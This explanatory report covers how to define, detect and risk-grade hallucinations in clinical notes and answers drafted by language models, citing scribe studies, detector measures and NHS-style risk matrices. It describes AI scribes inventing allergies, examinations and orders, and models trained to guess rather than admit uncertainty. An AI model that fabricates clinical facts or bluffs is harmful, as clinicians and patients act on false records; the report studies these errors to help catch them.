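# Detecting Hallucinations in Clinical Text from Language Models and Grading Their Risk

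## Hallucinations in clinical text and what a risk-graded classifier does

Language models now draft clinical notes, summarise patient records and answer medical questions. They sometimes produce statements with no basis in the material they worked from, usually called hallucinations. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that listen to or read a consultation and draft the clinical note. In a recording of a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but one product's note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and the next clinician to treat the patient would withhold it because of the recorded allergy. The study involved no real patients, so nobody was harmed, but the products are on the market.

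A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the chosen reference contradicts or does not support. The reference is what the statement is checked against, such as the consultation transcript, the patient record, or medical guidelines and studies. Authors disagree about how broadly to define the term. The opposite fault is an omission, a clinically relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out.

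### Who writes with language models, and who reads the result

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of the 1,342 US physicians who responded said they used AI in their practice to document visits, charts or billing codes, which is the work of an AI scribe, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The share using it to summarise charts was also 28%, up from 12% in 2024, while 19% used it to reply to patients' messages and 17% to help with diagnosis. Patients also put health questions to chatbots directly. In KFF's poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had done this in the past year.

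These uses differ in who could catch a mistake. In WXXI News' *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), family physician Mara Gordon describes using a phone app as her scribe to record visits. Because she was in the room, she can compare the draft with what she remembers. The doctor who receives a discharge summary usually was not on the ward and would have to open the record to check it. A patient reading a chatbot's answer has no record to check it against and usually no training to judge it. Decision support, meaning software that proposes a diagnosis or a treatment, influences prescriptions most directly.

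None of these readers can tell from the tone of the text whether it is correct. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, point out that older and weaker language models often produced nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot. Modern models write an invented sentence as smoothly as a correct one.

Language models hallucinate partly because of how developers train them. A model that learns to predict the next word picks up spelling and grammar from recurring patterns, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday that way. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified setting that the hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly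 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to models before developers correct them in later training. Those corrections are harder because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong but scored slightly above GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

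Nearly everything that matters about one patient is a one-off detail of this kind. When the recording loses it, the software can only guess or leave the field blank. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and Fox and colleagues found that the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A checker that has the transcript can catch such errors more easily than the model that wrote the note, because it can search for the words that should support a statement and find them missing.

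### Two outputs

A detector is any automatic method that labels a statement or note as hallucinated or not, or gives the probability that it is. Detectors often work on claims, which are the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. For example, "allergic to aspirin, pain began on 9 August" contains two claims. A risk-graded classifier also outputs a severity grade, a category for how much harm the error could cause if nobody corrected it. Risk includes both this severity and how likely the error is to occur and to lead to harm.

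The need for the second output shows up as soon as someone counts. In the scribe study a patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and the note printed a calendar date in August 2026, which was simply the software's reading of "yesterday" on the day the researchers ran it. In a plain hallucination rate this date counts as one error and the aspirin allergy counts as one error. Fox and colleagues had 44 findings of the date kind among 618, and the pair of language models that verified them rated only two of the 44 as highly important. A vendor could remove all 44, report 7% fewer errors, and leave the aspirin allergy where it was. (Dates are not always harmless. A separate written rubric graded 12 of the same 44 as critical, and in a stroke the hour of onset decides which treatments are still open.)

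Grading risk without detecting hallucinations also fails, because the grade doesn't separate correct statements from incorrect ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes scoring medical answers by whether they contain language that could plausibly lead to harm if someone acted on it, deliberately ignoring whether the answer is correct. These scores can rank answers by how much is at stake. But a clinical note consists largely of doses, allergies and instructions, and the stakes are as high for a correct dose as for an incorrect one. A reviewer who received only the grade would have to recheck most of the note.

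Published systems mostly supply only one of the two outputs, or substitute a related measure for the second, the estimate of harm. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a set of safety checks for chatbots that patients use, scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a hallucination, but does not estimate the harm. *CuraView* (2026) checks discharge summaries against the patient record and grades the evidence for each statement on four levels, from strong support to direct contradiction, which it treats as the most urgent. These grades can differ from the potential for harm. A follow-up date that the record contradicts would get the worst grade, while an invented allergy that the record does not mention would be graded one level less severe, even though it could do more harm.

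*HalluCXR* (2026), which covers chest X-ray descriptions, is closer to the full design. It uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to check another model's output, to identify the type of each hallucination and grade its severity from 1 (no clinical impact) to 3 (wrong treatment or a missed finding). The judge's severity grades were within one point of the human grades in 97.1% of 175 samples. This is a lenient test on a three-point scale, because the grades fail it only when one is 1 and the other is 3.

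Clinicians can produce both outputs by hand. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that a model had drafted from consultation transcripts. They marked 191 (1.47%) as hallucinated and 84 of those as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Few studies analyse the risk to patients. A review cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, found that only one of 30 studies did.

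### The measures

Six measures recur in the evidence on detectors, and an invented example helps explain most of them. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 claims, of which 15 are hallucinated, close to the rate per sentence that Asgari and colleagues found. It flags 34 claims, of which 14 are hallucinated and 20 are not.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of real errors that the detector flags | 14 of 15, or 93% |
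| False-alarm rate | Share of correct claims that the detector flags | 20 of 985, or 2% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flags that point to a real error | 14 of 34, or 41% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a random hallucinated item scores higher than a random correct one; 50% is a coin toss | *CareGuardAI* reached 77% on 200 test samples |
| Calibration | Match between stated probabilities and how often the detector is right | Of 100 claims with a stated 80% probability of error, about 80 are errors |
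| Kappa | Agreement between raters, corrected for chance; 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level | Two doctors who each flag 10% of claims and agree on 90% of them score 0.44 |

Kappa is low in this example because much of the agreement could arise by chance. Two doctors who each flagged a tenth of the claims at random would still agree on 82% of them, nearly always because neither flagged the claim. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 90% observed agreement gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

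Positive predictive value needs the most care because it depends on how common errors are in the text. If a third of the claims in the example were hallucinated and nothing else changed, the detector's positive predictive value would rise from 41% to about 96%. *HalluCXR* reports a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.943 against 250 human-labelled records. A hospital whose notes contain one bad sentence in seventy should not expect that precision.

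A detector with a high positive predictive value can still miss many errors. In the scribe study, a physician reviewed a blind sample and upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, a positive predictive value of 95% (interval 77% to 99%). The same physician also reviewed nine candidate errors that the automatic panel had rejected and judged all nine to be genuine.

### Rates with 2026 models

Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, scored hallucination and safety risk separately. In April 2026, they asked five public chatbots 24 patient questions about acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that can become dangerous within days. Typical questions were when to go to hospital and when to start eating again. Two gastroenterologists scored each answer from 0 to 3 on both hallucination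 and safety risk, without knowing which model had written it. A third settled their disagreements.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination (of 24) | Of these, scored 1 / 2 / 3 | Answers with a safety risk (all scored 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 5 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 5 / 4 / 0 | 4 |
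| All five | 16 of 120 | 12 / 4 / 0 | 7 of 120 |

Of the answers, 13.3% contained a hallucination and 5.8% carried a risk, always low. The doctors saw no danger in at least nine of the 16 hallucinated answers. Qwen gave five times as many hallucinated answers as Grok, but both have the same figure in the last column.

GPT-5.4 produced no hallucinations in 24 answers, but with so small a sample its true rate could still be up to about 12%. Each model also answered each question only once. In their first, independent ratings, the doctors agreed moderately on whether an answer contained a hallucination (kappa 0.606) and somewhat better on whether it carried a risk (0.744), although the intervals overlap. General quality scores would have been a poor substitute for either rating. GPT-5.4 scored lowest on DISCERN, a standard questionnaire for the quality of health information, but had the fewest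 hallucinations.

Hallucination rates differ widely on other tasks. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which concerns stroke, the mean rate was 33.6% for language models working alone and 20.6% when several model components divided the work. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about bacteria that do not exist, and between 0.5% and 92% of answers were invented, depending on the model. That is not clinical text, but it shows how high the rate can be when a question has a false premise. For medical summaries alone, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a published range of 1.47% to 61.6%.

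Some of the spread comes from the unit of counting. Asgari and colleagues, whose figure is the low end of that range, counted sentences. Their notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the errors had fallen independently, about 35% of notes would have contained at least one. Fox and colleagues counted whole notes and found a verified failure in 31.3% of their 565. The two reported rates differ twenty-fold, mostly because of the different units. Even after conversion, they are not directly comparable, because the scribe study also counted omissions and errors tend to cluster in bad notes.

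Differing definitions account for more of the spread in reported rates. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed the literature up to July 2026 and concluded that differing concepts of hallucination make it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. Only five of their 21 sources were empirical. In some fields, few studies report hallucination figures at all. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found them in two of 11 studies. No published rate can replace a measurement on the text that a particular clinic produces.

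Anyone who builds a risk-graded classifier, or judges one that a vendor offers, has to start by defining the error and choosing a reference to check the text against. They then need a scale for harm so that clinicians can label examples consistently. Once the examples are labeled, the team can choose a detection method and test it on notes it has not used for development. The team uses the test results to set the alert thresholds, which trade missed errors against false alarms that take up clinicians' time. It also has to keep monitoring the system in daily use, because an update to the AI scribe can change the errors it makes.

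## Defining what counts as a hallucination

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend on the reference used to check it. For example, a clinical note may read "no known drug allergies" when the patient said so in the consultation but the hospital record lists a rash after penicillin. A reviewer with only the transcript will label the statement as supported, while a reviewer with the record will label it as false. Medical textbooks can't resolve the disagreement because they contain nothing about this patient. A team therefore has to choose its reference before it starts labelling. It also has to decide how much text gets one label, which kinds of error to distinguish, and how to handle statements that no one made but that a doctor would find reasonable.

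### Transcript, record or medical knowledge

The transcript is the natural reference for checking an AI scribe's note. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors marked a sentence as hallucinated if they found no evidence for it in the transcript. This rule requires only the note and the transcript, but it also counts facts with a legitimate source elsewhere as hallucinations. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a consultation about stomach pain and the note a model wrote from it. The note opens with "54-year-old male", although nobody in the transcript mentions the patient's age. The doctor reads from a chart during the visit, so the age may be correct, but only the chart could confirm it.

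In the scribe census, Fox and colleagues gave the products no patient records, and many of the errors they found were invented names, sexes and dates. When they excluded these errors because a record might have prevented them, the share of notes with a verified failure fell from 31.3% to 24.8%.

The record is also an imperfect reference, so if it disagrees with the note, the record may be the one that is wrong. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that the average human-written note contains at least one error and four omissions.

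A chatbot that answers a patient's question usually has neither document, so the reference has to be medical knowledge. Medical knowledge changes over time, so labellers have to name the guideline they use and its date. Some definitions mix this reference with the others. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study of discharge documents written for patients, defines hallucinations as content that the source documents do not support, but its examples include recommendations that depart from established guidelines. If a doctor deliberately chose a treatment outside the guideline, a faithful report of that choice would count as a hallucination under the example but not under the definition. It is better to label separately whether the text reports the doctor's decision correctly and whether the decision was good medicine.

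Contradictions within a text can be detected without an outside reference. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter gives the example of a summary that contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". At least one of these statements must be false, though the summary alone doesn't show which.

### Claims, sentences and notes

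The stomach-pain note also describes the patient as a "former smoker with a 15 pack-year history, quit 10 years ago". Pack-years are the packs smoked per day multiplied by the years of smoking. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years but didn't say how much, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. The transcript supports the other two claims, that he used to smoke and that he quit 10 years ago. The hallucinated share of this text is therefore one third if we count claims and 100% if we count sentences.

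The gap between error rates is wider still when we count whole notes. If a note has 30 sentences of three claims each and contains a single error, the error rate is 1.1% by claim, 3.3% by sentence and 100% by note. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had medical residents and researchers read scripts from 11 real outpatient visits aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The residents found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, an average of 2.9 per note, and 31 of the notes (70%) contained at least one.

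It can also be unclear what counts as one error. In the scribe census, a patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but one product's note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. A reviewer could count this as one wrong drug, or as one omission plus one invention. Fox and colleagues could also count the same error more than once, because they ran several searches over each note and did not merge the results. Their 618 findings fell to about 265 distinct errors when a model grouped those that a single correction would fix, and to between 352 and 529 when findings were grouped by similar wording.

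Omissions need a different unit from hallucinations because an omission leaves no sentence in the note to label. Asgari and colleagues counted hallucinations per sentence of the note and omissions per sentence of the transcript, so the two rates should not be added.

Claims are the best unit to label for a detector because a flag on a claim shows the clinician exactly what to check. Claim labels can also be added up into a rate per note. Rating the whole note takes less work than labeling its claims. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. Such ratings can show how many notes have a problem, but they cannot be used to train a detector to find the wrong words.

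### The published classes

Asgari and colleagues divide hallucinations into four classes. A fabrication is information with no evidence in the text, and a negation reverses a clinically relevant fact. In a causality error, the model gives a cause that the text does not support, and in a contextual error, it mixes unrelated topics. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations they found, and negations 30%. They classify omissions separately, by whether the missing detail concerns the current problem, the patient's history, or the explanation and plan.

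Hose, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, designed a broader scheme that covers errors at both the input and the output stage. Biro and colleagues used its four output classes:

- Omission: the model leaves out key information.
- Addition: the model adds inappropriate or irrelevant information.
- Wrong output: the model gives an incorrect response.
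- Irrelevant or misplaced text: the output is technically correct but does not suit the clinical context.

Irrelevant material could go into either the second or the fourth class, so labellers would need a rule for it. Counting errors by class still shows differences that can't be seen in a total. The two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested made almost the same number of errors per note (3.0 and 2.8), but omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's, while misplaced text made up 6% and 25%. A clinic would have to look for different kinds of errors in each product's notes.

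*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content from a model. It lists twelve types in five clusters: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. Most of the types assume that output is checked against medical knowledge, which suits chatbots and decision support better than scribes.

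The twelve types would be hard to use as labels. An invented drug name is classed as a "non-factual hallucination" and a false statement that the US regulator has approved a drug as a "factual hallucination", but the two definitions barely differ. Other types, such as "memory-based" and "bias-induced", are named after a cause. A labeller can see that an answer cites an obsolete guideline, but not whether the model learned the guideline in training or found it in a search. The types in Kim and colleagues' own annotation tool include "Contradicted Fact", which is not one of the twelve.

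The table applies the three sets of definitions to the same errors. The first two come from the scribe census.

| Error | Asgari and colleagues | Hose and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite aspirin allergy recorded after an inaudible answer | Fabrication | Addition | Non-factual |
| Swelling that the patient reported, recorded as denied | Negation | Wrong output | Input-conflicting |
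| A cause that the clinician never gave | Causality | Addition | Reasoning, if the cause is medically wrong |
| A correct fact under the wrong heading | No class | Misplaced text | No class |
| A stated diagnosis missing from the note | Omission | Omission | No class |

*Beyond the Factual vs. Hallucinatory Dichotomy* (Afroogh, Poreesmaiel and Jiao, 2025) proposes sorting medical answers into currently verifiable (a blood-test result), tentatively examinable (a treatment still under study) and predictive (a forecast of someone's recovery), which should not all be judged true or false today. The proposal is useful for chatbots, because it stops labellers from marking every unsettled statement as an error. It adds little for scribes, whose notes are checked against what people said. If a note says the doctor forecast a recovery in six weeks, the transcript shows straight away whether the doctor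 said so. The three categories also do not separate right from wrong, so they can supplement the other schemes but not replace them.

True statements can also mislead. Reiter's example is a basketball report that says one player led his team with 18 points and another "added 15", when the second player was on the opposing team. Reiter would count any statement that leads readers to a false belief as a hallucination. A labeller can apply this definition by writing out the implied claim, here that the two men were teammates, and checking whether it is true.

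### The dispute over clinical inference

The largest disagreement is over whether to count statements that nobody made but that a clinician might infer from the conversation. Vachhani and colleagues, who work for the documentation vendor Augnito, tested how the rules for counting hallucinations affect the measured rate. They had a model write notes from 100 consultation transcripts, and an LLM judge checked the notes under two sets of rules. Under the strict rules, the judge counted anything not directly stated in the transcript as a hallucination, and the average rate was 35.2%. Under the lenient rules, it accepted paraphrases, brand names, standard summary phrases and any "medically reasonable inference", and the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

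Inference accounts for only part of the drop. The lenient judge could also consult medical terminologies and look for evidence in every part of the consultation. The paper lists ten claims whose label changed from hallucinated to supported, and five of them involve no inference. The strict judge had rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient used the brand name Zestril. Few people would call either claim a hallucination. The close match with the human average is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two reviewers can flag the same share of claims while disagreeing about which ones are hallucinated.

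The case for accepting inference is that clinical notes are meant to include interpretation. In the stomach-pain consultation, the doctor stopped the ibuprofen, ordered a test for ulcer-causing bacteria and prescribed a drug to protect the stomach lining, but never said "peptic ulcer disease". A note without a diagnosis would leave the next reader to guess the reason for the plan. Vachhani and colleagues also warn that penalising such inferences may train models to leave out necessary reasoning.

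The case for the strict convention is that readers take a note as the clinician's own account, and the next doctor can't tell that the software supplied the diagnosis. The printed note also goes further than the inference allows. It lists "peptic ulcer disease" without a "likely", before any test results were back. It describes the patient as "alert, in no acute distress", which the paper justifies by his normal vital signs, but the printed transcript contains none. Fox and colleagues found worse cases of the same problem, in which notes of telephone consultations recorded physical examinations.

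The lenient rules are also inconsistent about orders. They require the judge to reject any test that nobody mentioned, yet the paper counts an order for a blood-sugar test as a valid inference if the patient has classic symptoms of diabetes. The test may be good practice, but a note that records an order nobody gave is false, and a colleague may assume that a result is pending.

Australian regulators draw their line close to the strict convention. GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* explains that a scribe that only transcribes and translates conversations is not a medical device, but it becomes one if it generates a diagnosis or treatment recommendation that the practitioner did not explicitly state. The supplier must then register it. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that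 the regulator is moving to compliance action against suppliers that skipped approval. The rule does not settle whether an inferred diagnosis is accurate, but a supplier that labels such diagnoses as "supported" would hide the outputs that determine whether its product is legally a medical device.

A reader's comment under Reiter's post suggests a narrower test, which allows an inference only if it follows from the source. If the source mentions type 1 diabetes, "insulin-dependent" is safe to write because it follows from the diagnosis. If the source mentions type 2 diabetes, "insulin-dependent" is a hallucination unless the source says so, because many of these patients do not need insulin. Peptic ulcer disease fails this test, since acid reflux could explain much of the same pain. The most practical solution is to label plausible inferences separately. The team can then calculate the hallucination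 rate with and without them, and the clinician can confirm or delete the inferred diagnosis.

### The withdrawn splint

Some errors fit none of the narrower classes. In one consultation in the scribe census, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, but immediately chose a brace instead, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica". Two of the three products recorded the splint as treatment given. One note read "Thumb spica applied".

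The thumb spica error is not a fabrication, because the clinician did say the words. It is closer to a negation error, since the note states what the clinician had just denied. But in a typical negation error, such as the swelling recorded as denied, the conversation contains one stable fact and the note reverses it. Here the clinician proposed the thumb spica and then withdrew the proposal, but the note kept the proposal. Fox and colleagues also have a class for plans recorded as completed, which covers the word "applied" but misses the main fault, because "thumb spica planned" would be wrong too. Hose and colleagues' "wrong output" category could include the error, but it could also include almost any false statement and doesn't help in finding similar errors.

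A checker that searches the transcript for supporting words will find "thumb spica" and may stop there. The lenient judge has this weakness because its instructions tell it to label a claim as supported as soon as it finds a direct mention among the facts taken from the transcript. If those facts include the proposal but not the withdrawal, the judge will miss the error.

The evidence that this is a separate class is weak. All 11 findings come from a single consultation and amount to about two distinct errors. A model classified them as outside the existing classes, and no human checked its decision. How often this happens is unknown. Still, clinicians do change their minds aloud, and a labelling team can cover such cases by adding a one-sentence rule.

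### A short labelling guide

1. Name the reference for each type of text. For a scribe's note, use the transcript for what happened in the visit and the record for age, identity and earlier history. For a chatbot's answer, use a named guideline with its date. If two references disagree, record both verdicts and ask a clinician.
2. Split every sentence into claims and label each one. Report the share of claims that are hallucinated and the share of notes with at least one.
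3. Before labelling a decision, read to the end of the transcript and go by the clinician's last word on it.
4. Choose one label per claim from the table below. Unsupported and contradicted claims are hallucinations. Report the rate with and without the inferred ones.
5. Give each hallucination a class that is visible in the text: invented, reversed, wrong detail, unstated cause, or wrong status (a proposed or withdrawn action recorded as done).
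6. List omissions separately, and search the whole note before recording one. If the fact is there under the wrong heading, record it as misplaced.
7. Count everything that one correction would fix as one error.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The reference states the claim in any wording, or the claim must be true if the reference is | "Lisinopril" for Zestril |
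| Inferred | A diagnosis that fits the facts but that nobody stated | "Peptic ulcer disease" |
| Unsupported | The reference contains no basis for the claim; always use this for unmentioned examination findings, doses, orders and completed actions | "15 pack-year history" |
| Contradicted | The reference says otherwise | "Thumb spica applied" |
| Not yet checkable | A chatbot's forecast, or a medical question that research has not settled | "You will recover within six weeks" |

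## Grading the harm an error could cause

Medical-device engineers and hospital safety teams graded the harm that errors could cause long before language models drafted clinical notes. They rate the severity and likelihood of the possible harm separately, then combine the two ratings.

### Severity, likelihood and the risk matrix

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. An annex splits the likelihood into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone. If a model invents an aspirin allergy, the dangerous situation is a false entry in a note that the next clinician will trust. It leads to injury only if nobody notices the error, the patient needs aspirin, and going without it makes the outcome worse. The standard lets manufacturers set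 their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

England's National Health Service (NHS) applies the same idea to health software through two standards. DCB0129, the subject of NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and practices that use the software. Both require a risk assessment, and according to NHS guidance for developers, health organisations cannot use a product that fails DCB0129. The standards date from 2009 and were last updated in 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI or ambient voice technology, which includes AI scribes. A consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

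NHS Digital and PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), on a new standard for children's health records, rates each hazard's severity and likelihood on five-level scales, then uses a matrix to convert the two ratings into a risk score. Asgari and colleagues used almost the same severity and likelihood tables for AI-drafted notes and added percentages to the likelihood levels. The matrix below combines the NHS scores with those percentages.

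| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 90%) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 5 is unacceptable, and a score of 4 means the organisation must remove the hazard or add a safeguard. A score of 3 is undesirable and tolerable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. A score of 2 is acceptable if further reduction is impractical or would cost more than it is worth, and a score of 1 needs no action.

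The severity level depends on both the injury and the number of patients:

| Severity level | If one patient is affected | If several patients are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | – | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury with slow recovery |
| Major | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury with slow recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
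| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, upset or inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, upset or inconvenience | – |

An error in one patient's note can therefore be graded Major at most. The grade rises to Catastrophic if the same fault recurs across patients. Suppose an update made an AI scribe record weekly doses of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, as daily ones. Daily methotrexate can kill, and every patient on the drug would be at risk.

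A safeguard usually changes the likelihood of harm but not its severity. In the children's records assessment, missing or inaccurate safety information initially scored 4. Prompts and staff training lowered this to 3, and the assessors noted that they could not reduce the severity. A hallucination detector works the same way. The false aspirin allergy is just as dangerous after a flag, but the clinician is more likely to delete it in time, so the benefit of detection should be counted in the likelihood estimate.

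### The results of Asgari and colleagues

The most detailed use of this method on AI-drafted notes is a study written entirely by employees of Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe and so has a commercial interest in the result. The first prompts they tested came from the company's product. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, changing the prompt or the workflow between experiments. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and nearly all the transcripts came from PriMock, a public set of mock consultations between doctors and actors. Pairs of doctors marked the errors as major or minor, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

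| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of these, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true per error, but the notes had more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. Even a perfect hallucination detector would therefore miss 77% of the major errors in this study.

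Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section (21%), where colleagues and patients look for instructions. The authors worried most about negations, which contradicted what the doctor had said and appeared mostly in the plan. Among major omissions, 55% concerned the current problem and 35% the patient's history, including medication and allergies.

The overall rates hide large differences between experiments:

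| Experiment (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: prompt with a template and style rules | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 5: model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 8: revised template and stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 11: output in fixed fields for record systems | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Experiment 8 used a prompt with instructions to include all important negative findings, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and keep quantities as spoken. Major omissions fell from 24 in Experiment 3 to 10, and major hallucinations from four to one. The drop in hallucinations could easily be chance because there were so few.

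Experiment 5 produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations (30%), and the team abandoned its design. Experiment 17 tested notes that clinicians had written, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. The 1.47% is therefore an average over a development programme, including its failures, not the error rate of a product.

The paper also describes its best results as better than human note-taking. It compares one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes with an earlier study's average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But the human figures include minor errors. With minor omissions included, Experiment 8 had 84 omissions, or 3.4 per note. That is still below four, but the margin is small and the two studies used different reviewers.

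### Experiment 8 on the matrix

A hallucination is major if it could change the patient's care. One major hallucination in 25 notes is a rate of 4%, which falls in the Low band. The risk score also depends on the consequence. If the hallucination could cause a severe injury from which the patient soon recovers, the consequence is Considerable and the score is 2. If it could cause death or lasting injury, the consequence is Major and the score is 3.

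A sample of 25 notes is too small to establish the likelihood, though. The exact 95% interval around one in 25 runs from about 0.1% to 20%, so the true rate could be Very low, Low or Medium. For both consequences the score could be 2 or 3, so the experiment can't show whether the risk is acceptable or undesirable.

A small sample with no major errors still leaves the true error rate uncertain. Experiment 11 had no major omissions in 25 notes, but the same kind of interval reaches 14%, which is in the Medium band. A team would need about 370 consecutive notes without a major error to bring the upper limit below 1%.

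The ten major omissions in Experiment 8 give a higher likelihood. If each was in a different note, 40% of notes had one, which is Medium, and the score is 3 for either consequence. The choice of unit also affects the likelihood rating for hallucinations. Across all 18 experiments, 0.65% of note sentences contained a major hallucination, which would be Very low, but as many as 18.7% of notes could have contained one, which is Medium. The percentages were meant for notes, so the team should use the rate per note.

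NHS Digital and PRSB rate the likelihood of harm, whereas Asgari and colleagues measure how often the error occurs. Suppose that 4% of notes contain a major hallucination, that clinicians miss half of these when they sign, and that one in 20 of the missed errors injures a patient. The likelihood of harm is then 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.1%. The hazard's likelihood rating drops from Low to Very low, so a Major consequence scores 2 instead of 3.

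But a hospital group that produces 100,000 notes a year would injure 100 patients at that rate. In the NHS table, Very low means a negligible or nearly negligible possibility, and 100 injuries a year is not negligible. A safety team should therefore write the expected number of injuries per year next to the matrix score. The team will have to guess some of the inputs, but it can then see which guess affects the total most and measure that input.

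### Grading a single claim

The matrix works for a hazard, meaning a type of error across many notes. A risk-graded classifier grades individual claims, so it needs only a severity scale. Many existing scales don't fit because they grade harm that has already happened. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gives the scales of the World Health Organization and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality as examples. An error in a draft has not hurt anyone yet, so the grader has to judge the harm it could cause.

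Predicting an injury from one line in a note is hard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, use a rubric that mostly replaces this prediction with an easier question, namely what the next clinician would do. The grader works through four steps:

1. If a competent clinician would plausibly act differently because of the error, grade it critical.
2. If not, but the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, such as a missing allergy, also grade it critical.
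3. If neither applies but the error makes the note a materially worse record, grade it supporting.
4. Grade everything else peripheral.

A grader who is still undecided between two grades chooses the lower one. In the rubric's examples, a wrong dose or an invented examination is critical, a missing remark that the patient lives alone is usually supporting, and small talk is peripheral.

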